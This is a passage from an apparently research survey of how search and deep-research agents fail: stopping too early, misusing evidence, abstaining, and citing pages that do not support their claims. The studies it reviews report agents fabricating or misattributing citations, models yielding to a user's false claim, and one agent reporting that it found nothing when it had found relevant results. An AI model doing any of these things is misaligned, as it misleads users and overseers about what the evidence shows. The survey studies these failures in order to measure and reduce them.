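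Newer agents show the same tension. Liu and colleagues describe two questions on which GLM 5.1 and Kimi K2.6 got opposite results. The first depended on identifying the author of a 2020 article. GLM 5.1 focused on the people involved, checked them one by one, and found the author in 19 turns. Kimi K2.6 changed direction 54 times and used 90 turns without finding the author. The second question required identifying a US state from several clues. Kimi K2.6 went through candidate states until it reached the correct one, Idaho, while GLM 5.1 decided early that the place was Uttarakhand, in India, and explained away every clue that didn't fit. Across all 830 questions, GLM 5.1 was right and Kimi K2.6 wrong on 109, and the reverse was true on 68.

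Agents seem especially unlikely to abandon a whole project. In the two case studies of *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), the agents' own AI reviewers repeatedly gave negative verdicts, but neither agent started over, even though both had the tools to do so. One failed to build a detector, then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. The task required a paper, which may have pushed the agent toward this outcome. Changing direction more often is not enough by itself. In machine-learning development, *TraceML* (2026) found that humans changed direction on 25% of steps, the agent Codex on 9% and the agent MLEvolve on 58%, but MLEvolve's changes brought no net gain.

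### Stopping too early

*SciExplore* (2026) describes a simple case of an agent ending its search too early. A user asked for mutations in the RNLS gene associated with amyloid deposits in the brain. The agent ran one reasonable search, saw no match on the first page of results, and concluded that no such evidence existed. It could have tried synonyms or a database of genetic studies.

Stronger models also stop early when an acceptable answer appears near the top. In a hard shopping test in *CAVEAT* (2026), the site controlled the order of the products and placed the best one far down the list. In all 50 of its failed runs, GPT-5.6 Sol stopped on the first of 88 pages and bought a product that met the requirements but was not the best. Stopping after a few good options would be reasonable if the first page were a fair sample of the products.

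Some models tend to stop searching too early, and others too late. In *HALT* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter agent stopped before its evidence passed a sufficiency check on 51% to 79% of questions, depending on the dataset. A 3-billion-parameter agent more often kept searching after it had enough evidence. Simple instructions don't reliably correct this. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), telling one small model it could stop made it stop earlier regardless of the evidence, and small models that were told their search budget tended to answer when it ran out.

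### Error counts on short-answer questions

To count these failures on short-answer questions, Yu and colleagues ran MiroThinker-30B and GPT-5-mini in the same framework, MiroFlow, and limited the agents to searching and fetching pages. They used 100 questions from each of BrowseComp, its Chinese counterpart BrowseComp-ZH, and XBench-DS, a Chinese benchmark of multi-step searches. They added 103 text-only questions from GAIA, which tests general assistants.

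The study divides errors into two levels. System-level errors concern a single step, such as a malformed tool call, the wrong tool or a page that blocks the agent. Software extracted each tool call and the reasoning before it, and GPT-5 checked whether they matched. Task-level errors concern the search as a whole, and GPT-5 labelled these from the run's transcript.

The system-level counts cover MiroThinker only.

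| | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | GAIA | XBench-DS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total steps | 4,666 | 6,170 | 4,362 | 4,376 |
| Steps with an error | 24.9% | 21.2% | 72.1% | 37.2% |
| Tool unsuited to the action | 434 | 286 | 1,227 | 650 |
| Tool unsuited to the subject | 72 | 426 | 1,163 | 369 |
| Page blocked the agent | 392 | 437 | 30 | 268 |
| Nonexistent tool | 109 | 70 | 232 | 236 |
| Other errors | 155 | 90 | 493 | 103 |
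| Correct answers | 17% | 42% | 63% | 73% |

A typical mistake was to paste a page's address into the search engine instead of opening the page. Yu and colleagues write that XBench-DS had the highest concentration of system-level errors, but in their own figures GAIA's is much higher. The two levels also don't separate planning failures from problems with the sources. System-level errors include both looking up a scientific preprint in Wikipedia, which is a planning failure because the source is poorly chosen, and reaching a page that blocks automated visitors, which the agent can't control.

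The next table gives the number of runs with each task-level label. MiroThinker comes first in each cell and GPT-5-mini second.

| | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | GAIA | XBench-DS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 17 / 14 | 45 / 27 | 64 / 53 | 72 / 19 |
| Neglected evidence | 12 / 2 | 8 / 1 | 12 / 1 | 18 / 2 |
| Relied on snippets | 17 / 20 | 9 / 14 | 5 / 4 | 3 / 0 |
| Stopped too early | 4 / 20 | 1 / 38 | 12 / 41 | 1 / 75 |
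| Detour or loop | 9 / 3 | 8 / 0 | 7 / 1 | 2 / 1 |
| Ineffective queries | 47 / 41 | 25 / 20 | 3 / 3 | 4 / 3 |
| Correct answers | 17% / 15% | 42% / 29% | 63% / 56% | 73% / 41% |

The models differ most in when they stop. On XBench-DS, GPT-5 labelled 75 of GPT-5-mini's runs as premature stops and one of MiroThinker's. MiroThinker more often had useful evidence but failed to use it, which is a synthesis failure.

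Yu and colleagues also describe ineffective queries as a particular weakness of MiroThinker, but the counts don't support this, since the two models have similar counts on every benchmark. Ineffective queries seem to depend mostly on the questions, and BrowseComp's questions are designed to have answers that are hard to search for. Small differences in the counts are also unreliable, because MiroThinker's labels add up to 106 on BrowseComp and 96 on BrowseComp-ZH, though each benchmark had 100 runs.

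### Do the labels predict accuracy?

Yu and colleagues report a strong positive correlation between the share of runs without errors and the share of correct answers, and say this confirms that their categories are valid. The correlation is about 0.94 across the eight combinations of model and benchmark. For MiroThinker, the two shares differ by at most three percentage points.

However, the published prompt gives the judge, GPT-5, the reference answer along with the transcript, and defines success as retrieving everything needed to match that answer. A judge that ignored the search and only checked the final answer would produce nearly the same "no error" rate for MiroThinker. The correlation therefore can't show that the labels identify real faults in the search. The published prompt may also differ from the one that produced the results, because it lacks two of the categories in the table,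 neglected evidence and reliance on snippets.

The system-level prompt contains no reference answer, and its labels show no such correlation. On GAIA, 72% of steps had errors and 63% of answers were correct, while on BrowseComp, 25% of steps had errors and 17% of answers were correct. Error counts therefore do not necessarily predict accuracy, but this comparison does not directly test the task-level labels, since agents can recover from a bad tool call and the benchmarks differ in difficulty.

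GPT-5-mini's results on XBench-DS are the main exception to the close match, because at least 22 of its 41 correct runs received an error label. Only six runs had a label other than premature stopping, so at least 16 of the 75 premature stops ended in a correct answer. GPT-5-mini may have produced these answers by chance or from its training data, or GPT-5's labels may have required more evidence than the question needed. The 75 is therefore better read as a count of runs that GPT-5 labeled too short than as a count of failures.

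Liu and colleagues provide a more independent test because they use the document labels in BrowseComp-Plus, which human annotators made without seeing these agents' runs. On the 366 questions where some agents found a decisive document and others did not, those that found one answered correctly 73.8% of the time, and the others 2.2%. This is good evidence that finding the right material matters a great deal, but it does not show whether GPT-5 can correctly identify why an agent failed to find it.

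### Error counts on reports

For reports, Yu and colleagues used 100 tasks from DeepResearch Bench and two frameworks, Open Deep Research running on GPT-5 and Step Deep Research running on Step-3.5-Flash. GPT-5 also labeled the reports and could give each one more than one label.

| | Open Deep Research | Step Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| No error | 44 | 13 |
| Goal drift | 51 | 7 |
| Unsupported synthesis | 25 | 80 |
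| Neglected contradictions or biased sourcing | 10 | 23 |
| More than one error type | 21 | 22 |
| Report quality score | 0.536 | 0.480 |
| Citation score | 0.468 | 0.414 |

In goal drift, the agent gives increasing attention to side issues as material accumulates, and its final report departs from the user's instructions. The label covers both drift that starts as a detour during the search and drift that appears only in the writing. Unsupported synthesis was the main problem for Step Deep Research. In a report on the economic effects of small airports, the agent gave precise job and output figures and cited studies it had failed to open.

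The two systems differ strikingly, but the cause is unclear because they use different frameworks and different models. GPT-5 also judged the reports, and only one of the systems used GPT-5 to write them. The systems' quality scores are much closer together than their error counts.

### Larger budgets and more finished answers

*When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* (2026) tests whether allowing an agent more search rounds and a longer context solves these problems. Its questions ask for several facts from different pages, such as every submission deadline for a conference. The researchers trained WebExplorer-8B, an 8-billion-parameter web agent, on three mixtures of human-checked and automatically built tasks, then tested it on 150 new questions with different limits on rounds and context length. A second model, GPT-4.1-mini, judged whether each answer was fully correct, and its verdicts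 matched those of human annotators on 48 of 50 answers.

Each cell gives the share of questions with a finished answer, followed by the share with a fully correct one.

| Training | 8 rounds, 16,000 tokens | 16 rounds, 16,000 tokens | 16 rounds, 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 37.3% / 16.0% | 50.7% / 22.0% | 55.3% / 20.7% |
| Human-checked tasks | 74.7% / 29.3% | 88.7% / 31.3% | 93.3% / 27.3% |
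| Half of each | 74.7% / 36.0% | 91.3% / 30.7% | 91.3% / 30.7% |
| Mostly automatic tasks | 96.0% / 28.0% | 96.0% / 33.3% | 99.3% / 32.0% |

The model trained on human-checked tasks finished 28 more questions with the largest budget than with the smallest, but answered three fewer correctly, which is too small a difference to show that accuracy fell. Partial credit rose somewhat, so some of the extra answers had value. The gap between finishing and being correct was widest on the 50 human-checked test questions, where the model trained mostly on automatic tasks finished 92% and got 14% fully right with 16 rounds and 16,000 tokens.

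The training reward may explain part of this gap. It was a correctness score plus up to 0.3 points for format and up to 0.5 for productive tool use, so a wrong answer could still earn 0.8. On one question about Angry Birds series, the agent found two of seven items, stopped after five of 16 rounds, and scored 1.58 out of a possible 1.8. The researchers did not train a model with a different reward to test this explanation.

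The study also counted loops and early stops among the answers that were not fully correct. It defined a loop as at least five consecutive searches with similar wording and no new content. In one run, an agent looking for two researchers' roles at the *VLDB Journal* spent rounds 7 to 12 on variants of one query and kept getting a page it had already found in round 3. Another agent found their roles at PVLDB, a related publication, but reported that it had found nothing. The study counts this as a mistake, but the question may be partly at fault because the two publications are separate.

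A model stopped early if it answered with less than 60% of the expected items before using half its allowed rounds. For the model trained on human-checked tasks, early stops rose from 8 to 34 when the limit went from 8 to 16 rounds. Much of that increase comes from the definition, because an incomplete answer in round 6 counts as early under the 16-round limit but not under the 8-round limit. The 16,000-token and 64,000-token settings both allow 16 rounds, so comparing them avoids this problem. Early stops still rose from 34 to 42 for that model and from 39 to 50 for the one trained mostly on automatic tasks, while the number of loops barely changed.

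## Wrong answers from the right evidence

An answer-synthesis failure occurs when an agent's answer departs from what its gathered evidence warrants. An agent that has the statistics office's full passenger table and still copies the wrong row has failed in this way, and more searching would not help it. The answer is judged against the gathered evidence, which can disagree with the reference answer. If the office had misprinted the 2012 figure of 412,000 as 421,000 and no other source contradicted it, reporting 421,000 would be wrong but would not be a synthesis failure. It would be a synthesis failure to guess 412,000 after reading only the newspaper's forecast, even though the answer is correct.

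### Adequate evidence

Evidence is adequate if a careful reader could derive the correct answer from it. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) had annotators apply a test like this when building *BrowseComp-Plus*. The annotators marked the text that justified each clue in a question, then decided whether a person could answer the entire question from that text. If a question described someone by five characteristics, the documents had to confirm all five. Of the 1,005 questions that reached this stage, 830 passed.

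The annotators also marked "gold" documents, which contain the final answer, though not necessarily in the same words. For example, a list of an author's seven publications contains the answer "7" even if the numeral never appears. But a gold document may not be adequate by itself. The passenger table contains the figure 412,000, but a reader with only the table cannot tell which year the question is about.

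*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a related property that does not require knowing the correct answer. A context is sufficient for a question if some plausible answer follows from the information in it. The misprinted table, together with the pages on the ship and its starting date, would be sufficient but not adequate. In the paper's examples, a reader may use general knowledge but may not invent links. "Ali lives in Paris" does not settle which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas, but it does if the context adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille. The fact that Bob's mother was born in New York doesn't show that Bob was born there.

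### From a listed page to an answer

Before an agent can use a passage, a search has to find the source and the passage has to enter the model's context, the text available to the model as it writes. If either step fails, the wrong answer may not be a synthesis failure. *Search, Inspect, Fetch* (2026) traces an example by hand. The correct answer was the mosque Taj-ul-Masajid, and the search results listed three of the four gold pages. The agent instead opened parts of a list of the largest mosques and answered "Faisal Mosque". This is a planning failure because the agent chose the wrong page to read. On another question, the agent read a section containing the correct answer, "Red", but answered "white", which is a synthesis failure.

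Liu and colleagues, whose six agents searched the BrowseComp-Plus documents, group these cases together. They count a "utilization gap" whenever at least one gold document appeared in the results and the agent gave a wrong answer or none. Utilization gaps made up 52% of Kimi K2.6's errors and 36% to 48% of the other agents', but this is not a count of synthesis failures. Each search result showed only the first 512 tokens of a document, and Chen and colleagues found that for 13.5% of questions no gold document contains the answer in those tokens. In 43% of gpt-oss-120b's utilization gaps, the agent had found only some of the gold documents. The category also includes runs that ended before the agent could answer, and it leaves out agents that answered with too little evidence.

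A search tool can also retrieve the right page but return the wrong part of it, which *Programmatic Search Agents* (2026) calls an "evidence-delivery gap". A user agent faces the same risk when it relies on Zhong and colleagues' content agents to select what to return.

### Accuracy as a weighted sum

An agent's accuracy depends on how often it has adequate evidence, how well it answers when it does, and how often it is right anyway when it does not. If $E$ means that the evidence is adequate and $C$ that the answer is correct, then

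$$P(C) = P(E)\,P(C \mid E) + \big(1 - P(E)\big)\,P(C \mid \text{not } E).$$

Joren and colleagues' results are an example, if we treat sufficient context as adequate evidence. Human annotators judged that 63 of 115 questions came with sufficient context. The models are from 2024, so the arithmetic is more interesting than the scores.

| Correct answers | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
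| With sufficient context | 52 of 63 (82.5%) | 54 of 63 (85.7%) |
| Without sufficient context | 12 of 52 (23.1%) | 5 of 52 (9.6%) |
| All questions | 64 of 115 (55.7%) | 59 of 115 (51.3%) |

For GPT-4o, the sum is $0.548 \times 0.825 + 0.452 \times 0.231 \approx 0.557$. Claude did slightly better with good evidence but worse overall, because it was right less often without good evidence. A developer who compared only the totals would wrongly conclude that GPT-4o is better at answering from good evidence.

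In *DeepResearch-Slice*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) express accuracy only as the chance of retrieving the evidence times the chance of using it. For GPT-4o this would give 45.2%, which omits the 12 correct answers it gave without sufficient context. The omission matters less on BrowseComp-Plus, because Liu and colleagues' agents were almost never right when they missed the gold documents.

The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much each repair would help. If GPT-4o had correctly answered every question that came with sufficient context, it would have gained 11 correct answers. If the other 52 questions had also come with sufficient context and GPT-4o had answered 82.5% of them correctly, it would have gained about 31, although those questions may be harder. The imbalance is larger on BrowseComp-Plus. GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% of the questions correctly with all the labelled evidence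 in its prompt, compared with 14.6% when it had to find the evidence with a keyword search engine. Annotators checked the remaining 6.5% and confirmed that the documents supported the correct answers, so the mistakes were GPT-4.1's.

### How agents misuse good evidence

An agent can overlook a passage that is in its context, particularly when irrelevant text surrounds it. In *DeepResearch-Slice*, Lu and colleagues address this by training a component to pick out relevant spans and delete everything else. The component raised the average score of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, from 19.1% to 33.0% on six sets of questions, without any change to the model itself. Removing irrelevant text may not explain the whole gain, because the component's training data came from two of the six sets, and choosing the right span is already part of answering.

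An agent may also use the right passage but misread it. It may take the wrong value from the right file, which *AGORA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about workplace documents, calls "evidence misidentification". It may also give a fact the wrong role, as *K-BrowseComp* (2026) found in agents browsing the Korean web. An agent would make this error if it treated the *Petrel* as the permanent replacement for the *Corvina*.

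Telling a model to check its work may not be enough to prevent misreadings. *Guessing Without Momentum* (2026) examined eight puzzle-game levels where one of a model's attempts had gone much worse than another. In six, the model found a useful rule during the worse attempt, then misread or miscompared evidence in its own tool output. A note stating the missed fact made the model more likely to take the right next step, but advice to check did not. Over whole games, a package that included such notes brought no detectable gain.

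Some answers are true but give the wrong level of detail. In *See and Remember* (2026), a web agent answered that a page was last updated in July 2023, but the question required a more precise date. This is a synthesis failure only if the evidence contained the full date; otherwise, "July 2023" was the best answer available.

Finally, an agent may have the evidence it needs but never give an answer. In AGORA, running out of context, turns or time accounts for 24.6% of GPT-5.5's failures and 69.6% of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's, but at most 1.1% for the DeepSeek V4 models. In some of those runs, the agent probably hadn't found the evidence either. In *LifeSearch* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes ended a run by asking the user a question, although the test had no user to reply. The question may have been a good one, so the harness is partly at fault.

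### Replaying a model's own mistake

An agent can also stick to an answer it has already given. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) tested this in November 2026 with four open-weight models. Each model first answered the 830 BrowseComp-Plus questions from memory. When an answer was wrong, the researchers inserted it into a new conversation with the same model about the same question.

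The experiment varied the evidence and how the wrong answer was presented. The models received no evidence, related text without the answer, passages from relevant documents that lacked the answer, or "complete" evidence, which contained the answer's exact wording and ran to at most 3,000 words. The wrong answer was absent, a tentative guess by the assistant, a confident statement by the assistant, or a claim by a user who was certain of it and asked the model to confirm it. The models could not search. There were 709 questions and 26,665 conditions, with one response per condition, and other models judged the responses.

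The table gives the results with complete evidence.

| | Qwen3.5 | Nemotron 3 Nano | Gemma 4 | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 285 | 523 | 542 | 493 |
| Correct, no earlier answer | 93.7% | 73.2% | 96.5% | 94.9% |
| Correct, confident earlier answer | 93.7% | 57.2% | 95.4% | 92.9% |
| Correct, insistent user | 90.2% | 40.3% | 94.1% | 82.4% |
| Repeated the error, confident earlier answer | 2.1% | 27.5% | 0.6% | 3.0% |
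| Repeated the error, insistent user | 1.1% | 49.1% | 0.6% | 4.7% |

When a false claim appeared as a confident earlier answer, Nemotron's accuracy fell by 16.1 percentage points and the other models' by two at most. When an insistent user made the claim, accuracy fell by 32.9 points for Nemotron and 12.6 for gpt-oss. Nemotron mostly repeated the user's error, while gpt-oss more often declined to answer. gpt-oss answered 67 questions correctly without the user's claim but not with it. With the claim, it abstained on 34 of them and repeated the error on 19. Some of these apparent abstentions may come from the wording, since a refusal to confirm a false claim can look like an abstention. The insistent version changed the speaker and also added a request for confirmation, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of social pressure from that of the request.

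Pagadala and colleagues then gave search tools to two models, testing Qwen3.5 on 25 questions and Nemotron on 26. When they placed a gold page at the top of the first results, the agents opened a decisive source in only 36% to 46% of runs. When they put the decisive passage in the prompt, Qwen3.5's accuracy was 51.0 points higher than with an irrelevant passage in the same place, and Nemotron's was 22.4 higher. The samples are small, and the 95% interval for Nemotron's gain runs from 7.7 to 40.0 points.

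Nemotron gained less mainly because it often failed to answer. In 19 of 51 runs with the decisive passage in its prompt, it searched until it reached the 20-round limit, then returned nothing when asked for a final answer. Without search tools, it answered 89% of these questions correctly from the same passages, so it could read them. The failed runs combine a planning failure, because Nemotron kept searching when it had adequate evidence, with a synthesis failure, because it wrote no final answer. The researchers had turned off the models' extended reasoning for these runs, and Nemotron might stop sooner with it on.

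Returning more search results uncovered more of the right documents but did not clearly improve accuracy. In a separate set of runs on 100 questions, where the conversation already contained a wrong answer, returning 20 results per search instead of five raised the share of gold documents found by 8.6 points. Accuracy rose by an estimated 0.5 points, with an interval from −5.0 to 6.0.

### Why supply the evidence?

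A trace records what an agent found and answered, but not what it would have answered with different material, so someone labelling the trace has to guess. Supplying the evidence lets researchers test part of that guess by comparing answers. In Pagadala and colleagues' main experiment, a model saw the same passages in the same order with and without its earlier answer, so missing evidence cannot explain why Nemotron did so much worse when shown its earlier answer.

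Blaming the search whenever evidence is missing can also hide synthesis failures. *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction* (2026) examines 1,248 wrong answers that Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1 Mini gave when they did not have all the supporting paragraphs. When the researchers supplied the missing paragraphs, only 335 of the answers (27%) became exact matches for the reference answer. Exact matching will have rejected some acceptable answers, but is unlikely to account for most of the other 913.

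Pagadala and colleagues counted evidence as "complete" if a relevant source included the answer's wording, which is a weaker requirement than adequacy. In Joren and colleagues' sample, 13% of the contexts that contained the reference answer were insufficient. Some of the errors Nemotron made without an earlier answer may therefore be due to insufficient evidence, although this would not explain the drop when the earlier answer was added.

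Real runs also involve much longer and less selective contexts than 3,000 words of chosen text. The median final context in Liu and colleagues' study was 52,000 to 86,000 tokens, depending on the agent, and most of it was search snippets. Agents also form their own hypotheses as they search. In K-BrowseComp, some agents settled on a candidate early, searched for support, and treated conditions they had not checked as satisfied. An experiment that supplies both the evidence and the wrong answer leaves out this interaction between planning and synthesis.

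Scoring errors can occur even when a model is given the evidence. In a side test by Pagadala and colleagues, all 800 of a small model's answers were correct, but the scoring program accepted only 154 of the 400 given without a wrong hint and none of the 400 given with one. The model had been asked to include a source marker, and the program rejected every answer that ended with a marker.

### When abstaining is correct

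An agent that lacks the evidence to answer a question should say so, but benchmarks often count this as an error. In *From Crawled to Published* (2025), a web agent was scored wrong on 63 BrowseComp-Plus questions. It found no adequate source for 33 of them and gave no answer. For the other 30, it named the wrong person, place or work and cited a source. Only these 30 confident answers look like synthesis failures.

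An answer can also be scored as correct when the evidence did not support it. On Joren and colleagues' 52 questions without sufficient context, GPT-4o abstained on 32, answered 12 correctly and got eight wrong. Under a strict definition, all 20 answers were synthesis failures, including the 12 correct ones. Some of those 12 probably came from the model's memory. A research agent may reasonably report what it remembers, but it should state that its sources didn't settle the question and not present the memory as a finding.

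Some recent models seem to rely on memory even when the search tool reports that it has no answer. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) removed the passages needed to answer a query from the search index and had the tool refuse the query. Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen3 models abstained, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 answered from memory. Among the models that abstained, the refusals cut hallucinated answers by 84% without lowering accuracy on answerable questions.

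A model is more likely to repeat an earlier wrong answer when the evidence is missing. In Pagadala and colleagues' conversations, Gemma 4 repeated a confident wrong answer 50.0% of the time when it had related but uninformative text, compared with 0.6% when it had complete evidence. Adding the wrong answer to the conversation led it to give that answer on 160 of the 383 questions on which it had otherwise abstained. The resistance to error shown in the table above therefore depends on having evidence that refutes the wrong answer.

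Abstention is harder to judge when the evidence is misleading. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) replaces the correct answer in a passage with a plausible false one and treats abstaining as the only correct response. That seems too strict if the model has no reason to doubt the passage, since the evidence then supports the false answer. If another source contradicts the passage, the agent should resolve the conflict or report it.

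Many questions can be answered only in part. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) tests models on such questions, where they should answer the parts that the evidence covers and abstain on the rest. An agent that has identified the *Halcyon* and its first full year but cannot find the passenger count should report the ship and the year and say that the count is missing.

An automatic judge could check whether an agent's evidence is sufficient, but such judges make mistakes. The one in *S2G-RAG* (2026) accepted only 6.4% of insufficient contexts but also rejected 31.6% of sufficient ones. An agent that abstained after every rejection would withhold many answers it could support. Joren and colleagues instead combined a sufficiency judge with the model's own confidence to decide when to abstain. Among the answers the models gave, this raised the share that were correct by 2% to 10%.

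## Synthesis failures in long reports

A report on how the *Halcyon* affected Maren Island might contain a hundred factual claims about passengers, fares, jobs and house prices. If five of them are wrong, calling the whole report right or wrong gives the user very little information, and an overall quality score may barely change. Researchers therefore split a report into claims and compare each with the evidence.

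Whether a cited source supports a claim is a separate question from whether the claim is true. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of investment research, describes a report that correctly put Synopsys's acquisition of Ansys at $35 billion but cited a web page that had never existed. In *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for comparing reports, the judge assesses support and truth separately. Other sources can show that a claim is true, but they don't make the original citation valid, and a page that fails to load isn't evidence against the claim.

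### Five kinds of error

| Error | What goes wrong | Example from the Maren Island report |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Nothing the agent gathered supports the claim | House prices rose 14%, although no page the agent read gives a figure |
| Misattribution | The agent gathered support for the claim but cites a source that lacks it | The correct passenger count for 2012, with a citation to the newspaper article that contains only a forecast |
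| Omission of retrieved evidence | The report leaves out a finding that would change what it says | The ferry created 60 jobs, with no mention that 45 of them are seasonal |
| Unreconciled contradiction | The report relies on sources that disagree and doesn't say so | Fares fell in 2012 according to one section and rose according to another |
| Drift from the request | The report answers a different question | Half the text describes the *Halcyon*'s engines |

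These categories describe how a report relates to the evidence and the request, not which detail is wrong. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) lists 19 ways to corrupt a claim for testing, such as changing a date, reversing cause and effect, or overgeneralizing. Any of these changes would make a sound claim a fabrication if no source supported the altered version.

Omission needs a narrow definition, because every report leaves out most of what the agent read. *DeepFact* (2026), which classifies factual errors in reports, counts only omissions of contradictory or qualifying evidence, but it includes accessible evidence that the agent never found. Failing to find such evidence points to a planning or retrieval problem, so here an omission is a synthesis failure only if the agent had already retrieved the evidence.

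Two different figures can both be right if they cover different periods. The *Halcyon* carried 131,000 passengers in part of 2011 and 412,000 in 2012. When sources do conflict, the report should say so. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) gives agents files containing false claims and fails a report only if it adopts those claims as its own. A report passes if it attributes a false claim to the files or states that the evidence conflicts. Other benchmarks are less strict. In one answer scored by *Mind2Web 2* (2025), a benchmark of long web searches, an agent cited two sources for the year 2016, and one of them gave 2017. The judge accepted the answer because its rules require only one supporting source.

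A judge has to look at the evidence a report doesn't use to find omissions. It also has to compare the report with the request to find drift, because a report that has drifted into discussing ferry engines may still contain only true, well-cited claims.

### When the cited page does not support the claim

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested the citations in reports written by 14 models, checking whether each link opened, whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the claim. For the 11 proprietary models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. Claude Opus 4.5 did best and GPT-5 Mini worst. A working link to a relevant page is therefore little assurance that the page supports the claim.

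The scoring probably makes the agents look worse than they are. A claim fails if the page contradicts it, doesn't mention it or leaves the judge uncertain. The program also applies a citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage, including some the agent may not have meant it to cover. Because the judge compares a claim with one cited page at a time, a claim that combines two sources can fail against both.

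When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, even though at least 92% of pages stayed on topic. The researchers attribute the drop to information overload. Longer searches may also lead to more claims that combine sources, which this scoring penalizes.

*Mind2Web 2* separates two reasons why a cited page may fail to support a claim. The page is irrelevant in a "retrieval error", and relevant but misreported in a "synthesis error". In an example of the second kind from *Deep FinResearch Bench*, a report said that the UK's competition authority had closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024, but the date on the cited page was 3 November. Both kinds are synthesis failures as defined earlier, because although a bad search may lead to a "retrieval error",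 the agent still made a claim and attached a page that doesn't support it.

In spring 2025, five systems and a group of people answered 30 tasks, and human annotators labelled the errors in their answers. Seven of OpenAI Deep Research's 30 answers (23%) contained an unsupported claim or an invalid link. For each of the other four systems, at least 50% did. In these percentages, a long answer with one bad citation counts the same as an answer with twenty. Simple copying mistakes count too. OpenAI's Operator, for instance, visited the right page for one task but gave a link that differed from the page's address by a few words. The human participants never invented a link, but they did misreport pages. One wrote the architect Liu Jiakun's name as "Lia".

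### The PING taxonomy

Checking a finished report against its citations doesn't show when an error arose. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) check the entire run, which they treat as a loop of planning, searching and summarizing. They use "hallucination" for every error they look for, and sort these errors into four types, whose initials spell PING.

| Type | What the agent does | Kind of failure |
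|---|---|---|
| Propagation | Plans a step on the basis of an earlier hallucination | Planning, following an earlier error |
| Intent | Ignores a restriction in the request or takes a step that departs from it | Planning |
| Noise-induced | Retrieves relevant evidence and makes too little use of it | Synthesis |
| Grounding | Fabricates or misattributes a claim | Synthesis |

A language model splits the agent's plans into single actions, its summaries and report into single claims, and the user's request into single restrictions. Zhan and colleagues call the restrictions "sub-queries", although the agent doesn't send them to any source. A sentence about job openings in Menlo Park and Seattle becomes two claims, but an instruction to search for issues "that have the specified label" stays whole because the condition is part of the action. The model also discards statements containing words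 such as "may" or "likely", so an unsupported claim goes unchecked if the agent hedges it.

The program checks claims in two rounds. In the first, it compares each claim in the report with the documents it cites, and each claim from an earlier summary with everything the agent has retrieved. It selects up to five relevant passages per claim. A small model trained to recognize when one text implies another accepts the clear cases, and a larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, decides the rest. The program stores the supported claims and the passages behind them.

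The second round examines the claims that failed. If a claim has a citation, the program searches all the retrieved documents. If one of them supports the claim, the error is misattribution. Otherwise, it is fabrication. If the claim comes from an earlier summary, the program compares it with up to ten similar claims that have already passed, because it may be a reasonable inference from them. If it isn't, it also counts as a fabrication. The grounding score is the share of claims with either error:

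$$H_G = \frac{|C_{\text{fabrication}}| + |C_{\text{misattribution}}|}{|C_{\text{total}}|}.$$

PING and *Mind2Web 2* can give the same bad citation different labels, as the next table shows.

| | Another retrieved page supports the claim | No retrieved page supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The cited page is relevant but says something else | Misattribution; synthesis error | Fabrication; synthesis error |
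| The cited page is irrelevant | Misattribution; retrieval error | Fabrication; retrieval error |

The first label in each cell is PING's, which depends on whether any document the agent had supports the claim. The second depends on whether the page the agent cited supports it. PING has no category for unreconciled contradictions. A claim passes if one document supports it, even if another contradicts it.

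**Measuring unused evidence.** For the noise-induced score, a program groups passages with similar content into clusters and ranks the clusters by their relevance to the user's restrictions. A cluster counts as used if at least one of its passages supports a claim. Each unused cluster $c$ receives a penalty

$$P_c = \frac{S_c \times N_c}{R_c},$$

where $S_c$ is the number of passages in the cluster, $R_c$ is its rank (1 is the most relevant), and $N_c$ is the number of lower-ranked clusters that the agent did use. The score compares the total penalty with an approximate worst case, in which the agent ignores the most relevant clusters and uses the others:

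$$H_N = \frac{\sum_c P_c}{P_{\text{worst}}}, \qquad P_{\text{worst}} \approx N_{\text{in}} \sum_{R_c=1}^{N_{\text{out}}} \frac{S_c}{R_c}.$$

Here $N_{\text{in}}$ is the number of used clusters and $N_{\text{out}}$ the number of unused ones. Suppose the agent writing the Maren Island report retrieves five clusters.

| Rank | Subject | Passages | Used? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Passenger numbers | 3 | Yes | |
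| 2 | Fares | 2 | No | 2 × 2 / 2 = 2 |
| 3 | Jobs | 1 | Yes | |
| 4 | House prices | 2 | No | 2 × 1 / 4 = 0.5 |
| 5 | The ship's design | 4 | Yes | |

The total penalty is 2.5. In the worst case, the agent would ignore the two top clusters and use the other three, for a penalty of 3 × (3/1 + 2/2) = 12. The score is therefore 2.5/12, or about 0.21. If the agent had used the top three clusters and ignored the other two, the score would have been 0.

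**Intent and propagation.** Suppose a run contains $a$ actions, of which $d$ depart from the request, and the request contains $r$ restrictions, of which $m$ are not addressed by any action. The intent score adds the two shares:

$$H_I = \frac{d}{a} + \frac{m}{r}.$$

The two fractions have different denominators, so the sum can exceed 1 and is not a percentage of anything. If $b$ of the actions build on an earlier hallucination, the propagation score is their share of all actions:

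$$H_P = \frac{b}{a}.$$

### How far to trust the checks

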